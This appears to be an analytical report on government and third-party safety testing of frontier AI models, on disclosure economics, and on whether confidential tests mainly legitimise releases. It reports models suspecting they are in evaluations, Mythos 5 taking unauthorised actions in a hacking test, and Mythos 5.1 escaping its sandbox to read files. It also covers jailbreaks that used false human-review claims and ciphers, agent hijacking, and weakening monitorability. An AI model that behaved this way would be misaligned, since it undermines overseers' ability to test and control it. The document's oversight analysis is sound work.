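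Computing power limits tests in a similar way. An AI agent can often do more with more computing power, but testers usually cap how much it can use on a task. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changed both the models' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A low score may therefore reflect a low cap, which a well-funded attacker could exceed.

The version of a model that was tested may differ from the one people use, because companies often keep working on a model while outsiders test it. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2. It dated its observations 23 September and published them on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model. Models can also change after release. UK AISI's staff said that adding web search, links to other software or further training for specialised work might justify a new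 test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude Mythos 5 ran without safeguards. If a model without safeguards can't carry out an attack even when skilled testers help it, the same model with safeguards probably can't either. If it can, readers still need to know how well the safeguards work before they can judge the version they will use.

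**Evaluation awareness.** A model may recognise that it could be in a test, which can make its behaviour there a poor guide to its behaviour in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. To adjust for this, a reader would need to know how much the awareness alters the results. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic's system card for the model gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

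### What to make of silence

People often learn only that an institute has tested a model, not the result. Whether they should assume the worst depends on why they haven't heard it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied this problem separately in 1981. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has information about a product's quality, which he can report or withhold but can't lie about. He wants the customer to buy as much as possible, and the customer knows that.

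When a salesman withholds information about his product's quality, customers can infer that the quality is low. Suppose products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If customers assumed that a product with no published score was average, at 50, every salesman with a score above 50 would publish it. The products without published scores would then average 25, so every salesman with a score above 25 would publish too. This repeats until only the worst products have no published score. Milgrom concluded that customers should be extremely sceptical of missing information, and that a salesman who expects this scepticism does best to disclose everything.

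His argument requires that disclosure costs the salesman nothing and that the customer can tell when he is holding something back. For AI tests, both conditions often fail. Publishing the details of a biological weapons test could help someone make a weapon, and publishing test questions could let developers train a model to answer them. An institute has these reasons for secrecy whether the result is good or bad. The public may also not know that a test took place, in which case it can't infer anything from the institute's silence.

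How much silence should count against a model depends on how often the institute has an innocent reason for it. Suppose 90% of tests have good results, and an institute publishes good results when it can and hides bad ones. If secrecy rules prevent publication in 10% of cases, regardless of the result, a reader who hears nothing should think there is only a 47% chance that the result was good. If the rules apply in 80% of cases, the chance is 88%. If the institute never publishes anything, the chance stays at 90%, so its silence about a particular model is not evidence for or against that model.

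UK AISI withheld its biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Security is a believable reason, and it would have applied whether the results were harmless or worrying. But it explains the missing details better than the missing conclusion, because the institute could perhaps have summarised its findings without describing the tests. The omission might reasonably make a reader slightly less confident that the model is safe, but it isn't enough reason to assume that the institute found something terrible.

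A company resembles Milgrom's salesman more closely than an institute does. It knows what the institute found, benefits if customers think well of the model, and writes the system card. If the company reports an institute's favourable findings on hacking but omits its findings on biology, readers have some reason to suspect that the biology findings were worse, though less reason if the institute had forbidden the company to publish them.

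It also matters who decides whether a test takes place. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compared certification requested by sellers with certification requested by buyers. If a seller could have requested a certificate and didn't, buyers can infer that the seller has something to hide, but a buyer learns nothing about the product from her own decision not to have it inspected.

A company must consent to a government test, so a refusal may be evidence about the model. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, people could reasonably have asked whether it expected a bad result. But Anthropic let similar American organisations test the model, which a company hiding a dangerous ability would be unlikely to do. If UK AISI lacked the staff to test a model it had been offered, the lack of a test would not be evidence about the model.

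### Why a tester might reveal very little

In Milgrom's model, customers hear directly from the salesman, but a testing institute is an intermediary with interests of its own. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that in a range of markets, a certifier that could inspect products perfectly and had no competitors would choose to reveal only whether a product met some minimal standard.

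A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Sellers have products worth between £0 and £100, spread evenly, and buyers assume that anything uncertified is worthless. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, it does best to charge £50. Only sellers whose products are worth at least £50 will pay, so it earns an average of £25 per seller in the market. If it instead certifies every product submitted and publishes nothing else, buyers will pay the average value, £50, for a certified product. Every seller will then pay a fee of up to £50, because an uncertified product would sell for nothing. Charging £50 now earns the certifier twice as much, even though buyers learn nothing from the certificates.

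The government institutes do not fit this model well. They don't sell certificates, so they have no fees to maximise, and UK AISI has published detailed, unflattering findings that a profit-seeking monopolist would have kept to itself. But they need companies to give them access to models. An institute that wants every major company to take part has a reason to avoid reports that would drive away the companies with the most to hide, much as Lizzeri's certifier avoids losing the sellers of poor products. This could lead an institute to disclose little even if its staff were all honest and indifferent to money.

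Voluntary schemes in other fields also tend to disclose little detail. According to *Coarse Grades*, a study of how certifiers inform the public, private bodies such as Underwriters Laboratory, which gives products a pass or fail label, usually keep the exact results confidential. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances, gives the expected energy use and cost. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) conclude from theory that simple pass or fail tests are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose what information to provide, and that buyers would learn more if the standard for a pass were higher.

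"Tested by the government" is less informative than any of these labels, since a failing model can carry it too. That also affects companies' incentives. Lizzeri took product quality as fixed, but AI companies decide how much to spend on making a model safe. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that producers have a reason to improve only if the certifier reveals information. If companies with strong safeguards and companies with weak ones can both announce that the government has tested their models, the announcement does not reward stronger safeguards.

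Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Several organizations test frontier models, and some publish more than others. METR stated at the top of its summary of its work on Claude Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation but could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR also concluded that the model was a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. Because METR disclosed Anthropic's part in the editing, readers can give less weight to that conclusion.

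Competition among testers will help only if the public gives more credit to models whose testers publish more. If people are equally impressed by any tester, a company can choose the one least likely to embarrass it, and testers who want access will have a reason to publish less.

### A test built to win approval

An institute might be able to mislead people through its choice of test even if it publishes every result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that someone who designs a test can use it to win approval even from people who know exactly what he is doing.

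In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and will convict when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and convict only the guilty 30% if the investigation were perfect. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Whenever it points to guilt, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent. The prosecutor must report the result honestly, so his whole advantage comes from choosing the investigation.

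The same method works for AI models. Suppose that people think 70% of new models are safe and will accept a release only if they are 90% confident in it. A tester who wanted as many models accepted as possible would clear every safe model and some share *x* of the unsafe ones. The proportion of cleared models that are safe would be 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*x*). The tester can increase *x* until this falls to 0.9, at which point the test clears about 26% of the unsafe models and about 78% of all models. A perfect test would clear 70% of all models, and with no test people would accept none.

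The public makes no mistake in this example, because people wanted 90% confidence and 90% of the cleared models are safe. They can protect themselves by requiring higher confidence. If they insisted on 99%, the tester could clear only about 2% of the unsafe models without losing the public's approval.

But Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience knows how the test works and that the tester can't hide or distort the result. They say this is roughly true of drug trials, because researchers must register the design before enrolling patients. Kamenica's later survey of the theory (2019) also describes an audience that understands how the information was produced. Most people know very little about how an AI testing institute works, and some of UK AISI's methods are confidential.

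People can't protect themselves from a lax test if they don't know how it was designed. Suppose they believe the test clears 26% of unsafe models when it clears all of them. They will accept every model and think that one in ten is unsafe, when the true figure is three in ten.

Neither institute appears to design its tests to get models approved, but the companies want approval and control part of the design. A company can't choose the institute's questions, but it can decide which version to hand over, how long before the release, and how much the testers may change. Each decision affects how many unsafe models the test will catch. Critics who argue that testing mainly lends legitimacy to releases therefore need to show only that companies can keep a test weak and still announce that it took place, even if nobody rigged it.

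Governments may also want a model to be approved. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory to an official body that sometimes issues whatever message a political leader wants, while its audience can't tell when this has happened. In the original example, the reader starts out 90% confident that a model is safe, the test catches 60% of unsafe models, and a clean result raises the reader's confidence to 95.5%. If there were a 20% chance that somebody had dictated a clean report, confidence would rise only to 94.3%. The difference is small because the test was not very good. Independence matters more as an institute's tests improve. A clean result from a test that caught every unsafe model would justify complete confidence, but with the same 20% chance of interference it could justify no more than 97.7%.

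## Do confidential tests mainly lend legitimacy to releases?

A government test can make a release look officially approved even when nobody has interfered with the test or its result. Companies and ministers cite the tests to show that someone other than the developer has examined a model, often without saying what the testers found. Critics conclude that confidential testing mainly lends legitimacy to releases.

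### How companies and ministers cite the tests

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up Britain's institute, argued in 2023 that AI companies should not "mark their own homework". When the institute took its present name in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its new focus would help protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them. Both politicians presented the institute as a reason for the public to feel protected, though neither claimed that a tested model was safe.

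Companies tend to be just as careful with their words. When Anthropic announced its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, it said that the American and British institutes had jointly tested the model before deployment. Users did not learn that both teams had got past the model's safeguards until the institutes published their reports four weeks later.

Microsoft signed testing agreements with both governments in May 2026 and said that such agreements help build trust in AI. UK AISI described its part of the work as evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards.

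OpenAI made a more specific claim about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It wrote that the model was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company knew this partly from "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". A claim that testers found weaknesses and the company fixed them is more informative than a claim that outsiders had access. But OpenAI described its own tests and outside tests in one phrase, so readers can't tell how much of the evidence came from outsiders.

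The word "testing" can also refer to trials of a product's usefulness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with what the models achieved in "prerelease testing", such as software migrations and the design of three electronic devices. It adds that "testers" found the models clearer communicators than earlier versions. A hurried reader could easily confuse these trials with a safety evaluation.

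The table compares what companies and institutes made public about seven releases.

| Model and release date | Testers the company named | When a government institute had access | What the public learned | Institute's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI | Before release | Both teams got past the safeguards | After four weeks, without the British biology results |
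| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Nobody at first; UK AISI and others five months later | After release | Nothing about UK AISI's findings | No dedicated report |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Before and after release | Testers found security flaws and weak biological safeguards, and OpenAI made repairs | The details came from OpenAI |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | UK AISI and three private testers | Before release | Little about what each tester found | No dedicated report |
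| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | UK AISI | July 2026 tests, after release | The model took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs | August and October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR, in the system card's summary | UK AISI had no access before release | The model read files outside its test environment | UK AISI had no pre-release test to report |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | UK AISI and METR | Before release | The model often suspected a test, and some systems are getting harder to monitor | After 23 days |

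Readers could check the most about the last of these releases. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), covers the card's separate sections on UK AISI's and METR's tests. UK AISI then published its own account, in which it wrote that its pre-release tests indicated that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Customers had the company's account first, but within a month they could compare it with AISI's.

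Readers had less information when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ten weeks earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company ran most of the evaluations itself and that input from outside evaluators contributed to its launch decision. In the summary, Anthropic named METR and said its findings were consistent with Anthropic's own view of the model's ability to automate AI research. It also reported that "a partner" had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Readers of the summary can't tell who saw the incident or whether that tester agreed with the rating.

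Google named outside testers of Gemini 3 in its publicity but not in the documents that reported the results. Its launch announcement mentioned early access for bodies such as UK AISI, and a December post about its partnership with UK AISI named three private testers: Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode (Google DeepMind, 2025). The results appeared in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers four areas of severe risk: information about weapons of mass destruction, hacking, the automation of AI research, and harmful manipulation. Mowshowitz complained at the time that Google's safety documents did not name the outside testers. He hoped they included government institutes but found nothing to confirm it.

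Even specialists often have only these documents to work from. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. The Norwegian researchers set out to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not to evaluate the models.

### The argument against confidential testing

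The case that testing mainly legitimises releases depends on four claims:

- Companies choose whether and when to give a government access to a model.
- The public cannot see what the testers found.
- A bad result need not stop a release.
- Companies and governments still cite the testing as a credential.

If all four are true, a company can gain credibility from a test while running little risk of embarrassment or delay, even if everyone involved acts in good faith.

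Some critics go further and say that companies take part to gain approval. This is hard to prove because a company would sign the same agreement whether it wanted help finding flaws or a government's name in its announcement. The argument about the effects of testing is easier to check and doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a general version of this argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors often examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself, because the systems were easier to inspect. The auditors' reports reassured outsiders but included little about what the auditors had seen. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people usually responded by demanding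 more audits.

Only part of this applies to the AI institutes. Their staff attack the model directly, which is much more like inspecting a hospital's surgery than its paperwork. But when a company announces only that the tests took place, the public gets a short statement that experts have looked at the model, much like the audit opinions Power described.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu raised a similar worry about AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They warned that weak or vaguely defined audits could give false assurance that a company was following laws and norms, and could even help to excuse harmful systems. They wanted audits to specify who was checking what, and by which standard. Their argument supports better audits, which a government institute might be able to provide.

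"Safetywashing" often means using safety work to improve a company's image, but it can also mean presenting a more capable model as a safer one. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rose with their general ability, so a developer could do this. Most of the institutes' tests don't have this problem because they look for dangerous abilities, so a more capable model will generally raise more concern.

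For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, examined the kind of evaluations that governments use. Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society. They found that evaluations were useful for exploring a model's risks but could not by themselves show that the model, or a product built on it, was safe. A model might behave differently in use than in a laboratory. Developers could also game a test by training a model on the questions or choosing which results to report.

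The study gives critics good reason to say that a test alone is a poor credential. It doesn't support abandoning the tests, and the researchers wanted them to become part of a wider system of regulation.

### When a company chooses the time

The claim that companies control access is largely correct. Apollo Research (2026), which itself tests models for AI companies, noted that several of them had voluntarily given some outside evaluators access before release. A company can therefore refuse, or agree to a test that comes too late to affect the launch.

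Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini explained on 3 April that the company considered the release "experimental". When Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, Google did not answer, though it had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models. A spokesperson said only that Google had run its own tests before release.

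The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google added a much longer account, reporting significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. This version mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers used an open letter, published by PauseAI in August, to accuse Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. They cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI. It also said that it gave UK AISI the model only after the March release.

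In the Seoul text, companies promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risk. The text did not require a company to let a government test every model. The lawmakers therefore had a stronger case about disclosure than about the late test. Google published nothing about outside testers for a month and took five months to say who they were.

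Google could have defended part of the delay. If companies had to publish a full safety report on the day of a release, their staff might rush the evaluations or spend the last weeks writing instead of testing. A report published a month late can still describe careful work done before the launch. But a test that starts after the launch can't inform the decision to release the model, no matter when the report is published. UK AISI could still have found flaws in Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google to fix, but too late to give Google a reason to postpone the launch.

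The word "experimental" also weakened the promise. If a company can offer a model to the public and say that the real release comes later, it can call a test done in the weeks between "pre-release". Readers therefore need to know both when the testers got the model and when the public did.

UK AISI's exclusion from the Mythos 5.1 tests in September 2026 raised the timing problem again. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Neither side said whether British testers would get the model later. Ticong pointed out that a later test could still uncover problems, but that UK AISI had missed the period when Anthropic could change the safeguards before launch.

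Companies don't always make the choice alone. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). So the critics should say that UK AISI depends on the permission of a company or a foreign government.

Testers with permission may still lack time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers struggling with the pace of new models and the cost of computing. That makes the date of access more important, since a small team might need more than the week that would be enough for a large one. UK AISI also now thinks that risks are emerging earlier, while companies are still developing their models (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). A test shortly before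 launch may come too late to prevent harm from a model that a company's staff have already used for months.

### What outsiders can see, and the case for secrecy

The public can see some of the findings from these tests. In July 2026, UK AISI found that Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the limits of a hacking exercise, including trying to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute published an incident report on 4 August, and on 23 October it and Anthropic each released a separate analysis of the model's behaviour. However, the public could not see the findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first four weeks after its release, and still cannot see most of what UK AISI learned about Gemini.

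AISI (2026) called the episode a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's actions had affected real people and organisations. Outsiders could therefore compare the tester's account with the developer's. However, the institute had to explain why its own test had reached the outside world, so the case doesn't show that it would be as open about an equally bad result that stayed in the laboratory.

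UK AISI also publishes findings about the whole field. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests and is meant to give governments, industry and the public a shared understanding of what advanced AI can do. Readers can learn from it that safeguards are improving or that hacking ability is rising, but to decide whether to trust a particular release, they would need to know how that model performed.

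The institutes have three main reasons for withholding results, and each justifies a different amount of secrecy. The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold instructions, and sometimes to delay a warning until the company has repaired a flaw. It is rarely a good reason to hide the test date, the model version or the general areas tested. Even a short conclusion can occasionally be dangerous, for instance if it would show attackers that one model is unusually good at a particular step in making a weapon.

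Secrecy also keeps developers from gaming the tests, a weakness of evaluations that the Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers identified. This is a reason to keep the questions from companies, but hiding the results from the public does not protect the questions, especially when the tested company has already received the findings. An institute could report that testers broke a safeguard in four of ten attempts without revealing how they did it.

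Third, companies share more when they expect confidentiality. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government testers models at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, and internal security information. The company would probably have shared less if it had expected everything to appear in a public report a month later. Testers who know how a safeguard works can also find weaknesses that an outsider would miss, so some secrecy may make the tests better.

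But this defence works only because, as the critics claim, companies control access. A law requiring access would weaken the defence, though companies might then volunteer nothing beyond what the law required. For now, an institute with better access may have more to lose by publishing.

These three arguments explain why an honest institute might keep a test confidential, which is a good answer to a critic who assumes it has something to hide. But none of them shows that a confidential test should reassure anyone.

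### What happens after a bad result

A company can release a model despite a bad test result, and UK AISI has not asked for the power to prevent this. It wrote in October 2026 that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute to voluntary standards and best practice. Without that power, an institute has to persuade the company, persuade the rest of government to put pressure on the company, or publish the results.

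Anthropic made several changes after the Mythos 5 incident while continuing to release models. Ticong reported that the company paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic also raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. It said recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain.

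Anthropic published that card on 1 September, four weeks after UK AISI's incident report, and released Mythos 5.1 the same day. In Anthropic's own simulations, the new model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. This was some evidence of improvement, though the company cautioned that the simulations did not predict behaviour in real use. UK AISI could not check the improvement before launch because it did not have the model.

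Critics can fairly say that the finding did not stop the next release, though it did change Anthropic's procedures and its view of the risk. The public could judge this case only because the institute and the company had both published.

Other tests have led directly to repairs. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described two new security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use websites and software on a person's behalf. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's team did this by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI, and the method worked about half the time. OpenAI said it repaired the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

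UK AISI instead tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the British team early versions of the safeguards, access to the reasoning of its safety monitors, and models without the usual refusals. The team sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its software and policies and retrained some of the classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests and answers.

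Anthropic gave a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Government testers fooled early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and other encodings. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after one universal jailbreak hid a harmful exchange, because patching that attack alone would have left similar ones open. The company said repeated testing with close access worked better than a single evaluation.

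These accounts show that the testing was more than a ritual. The testers found specific flaws that the companies had missed, and the companies made specific repairs. For a customer, knowing what was wrong and what the company did about it is better than a credential.

Both accounts are limited as evidence because they come from the companies, which benefit if people think the process works. Neither company said how many of the reported problems it left unfixed, or what it decided about the harder ones. It's also easier to fix a software flaw than to remove a dangerous ability from a model, so the problems they fixed may not be typical of what testers find.

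CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but its testers attacked the released version, so customers had been using a product with the two flaws. A statement that the government had seen the product before release would have been accurate but would not have helped them. The example also suggests that tests after release are useful. Systems change after launch, testers improve, and some flaws appear only when a product is connected to everything its customers use.

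Companies have fixed some of the problems testers found, so testing does more than make releases look respectable. But the public doesn't know how often companies make these repairs, so it can't tell whether they justify confidence in a later model.

### What officials learn

Officials can also use findings that the public never sees. They might warn the operators of computer networks about a new kind of attack, decide which defences to pay for, or ask a company to limit access to a model. According to Ticong, Mythos 5 initially went only to selected American organisations after a US government review. A private assessment can therefore affect who gets a model. Without a testing institute, ministers would have to rely on the companies for this information.

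This would be a good reason to fund the institutes even if nobody outside government had heard of them. It rebuts the criticism that testing is pointless, but not the objection to using testing as a credential, because it doesn't show how much confidence an outsider should have in a particular release.

Officials could be trusted to check the evidence on everyone else's behalf, but only if citizens knew that the officials had seen the full results and would speak up about bad ones. Governments also have other interests in AI. According to AISI, the British prime minister promised on 22 September 2026 both to help AI deliver its benefits and to work towards secure development with "appropriate transparency". A minister can sincerely want both, but a citizen who suspects that the government puts growth first will not be reassured to hear that ministers have read a report she can't see.

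### Whether legitimacy is the main effect

Google DeepMind's use of UK AISI's name in the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute is the clearest support for the critics. The company answered a complaint about its safety promises by citing the institute's checks, although the institute had received the model too late to influence the launch. The institute's testers may well have helped Google in private, but the public had learned nothing about their findings.

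The tests of ChatGPT Agent suggest that confidential testing can do more than lend legitimacy to a release. CAISI found a way to hijack users' sessions, OpenAI fixed it, and the public could read about both the flaw and the fix. OpenAI may also have gained some prestige from working with the government, but its customers got a safer product. After the tests of Mythos 5.2, UK AISI published a warning about monitoring that probably worried careful readers more than it reassured them.

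The critics are therefore right about some releases and wrong about others, and readers can't tell which from a company's announcement alone. To establish whether confidential tests mainly lend legitimacy overall, both critics and defenders would need to know how many tests found serious problems, how often companies fixed problems or delayed a launch, and how many of the problems the companies would have found anyway. The institutes and the companies hold most of these figures.

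## What happened when the United States stopped publishing its test reports?

By May 2026 the American testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with AI companies, including some of unreleased models. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on its reviews. That same month the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. The public was therefore getting less information about the government's findings as the government did more to restrict dangerous models.

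Much of this became public only through unnamed officials. The table separates their accounts from events with a public record.

| Date in 2026 | Event | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | CAISI announces testing agreements with three companies; the page later disappears | The announcement and the dead link |
| 2 June | President Trump orders a classified process for testing models' hacking ability | The published order |
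| 9 June | The press reports that officials have told CAISI to pause its public reports | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department tells Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models | Anthropic's withdrawal of the models; the reasons come from press accounts |
| Later in June | Officials ask OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | An unnamed source and a leaked memo |
| 17 and 23 July | CAISI publishes reports on two Chinese models | The reports |
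| 4 August | Officials tell companies that they won't publish the new testing framework | Unnamed people who knew about the meeting |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | A public event |
| 8 November | The press reports that the White House wants the centre's staff to report to it informally | Two unnamed former officials |

### From the May announcement to the June halt

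When NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said they would help the centre "scale our work in the public interest". The announcement later disappeared from the website. According to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which relays a Reuters report, the link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's own site. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House gave Reuters an immediate explanation. The agreements may well have continued unchanged, but the public could no longer read the government's own description of them at that link.

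On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

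The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the three agencies to consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for telling the public. It also doesn't forbid CAISI from publishing. The classified process covers only hacking, while CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers.

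A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the newspaper's unnamed sources said officials feared that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who gave the instruction. Some of his colleagues thought the order had assigned CAISI's work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

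### What the centre published before and after June

CAISI had published very little about American models before the halt, so the halt changed less than the headlines suggested. Its predecessor, US AISI, reported on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. After the name changed in June 2025, all of CAISI's known reports on named models were about Chinese systems. It reported on three DeepSeek models in September 2025, then evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The public learned about its work on American models mainly from the companies, as when OpenAI described the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

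Publication did not stop completely, either. In early December 2026, NIST listed July reports on two more Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a later post on GLM-5.3, and several guidance documents. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November was therefore too sweeping when it said the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

The July reports were also detailed. CAISI (2026) published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 that described the tests, the set-up and the statistics. It finished the work on 8 July and published a summary nine days later, so the centre could still report quickly when officials allowed it to. Nobody has published the instruction. It may have covered only American models, or officials may have made exceptions for Chinese ones.

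### How Chinese models compared with American ones

For the first DeepSeek report, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the DeepSeek models as worse in almost every respect. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

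The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As an agent, it was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

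The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro was more balanced. CAISI (2026) judged that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. To combine results from different tests, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

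*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that an extra 200 points roughly tripled a model's odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance and Opus 4.6 about a 75% chance.

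These averages hide large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's hacking challenges, DeepSeek scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has kept private, they scored 44% and 78%.

Outsiders can't repeat a private test, but keeping it private stops developers from training their models on it. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate of the gap is therefore probably better than DeepSeek's.

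In July CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, two months before American officials reportedly asked companies to keep new models from the British institute. They published their assessment on 23 July. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to release its weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, by 27 July. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

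The institutes also tested whether models could exploit known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in an average of 20.

| Chinese model and report date | Weaknesses reported | Strengths reported |
|---|---|---|
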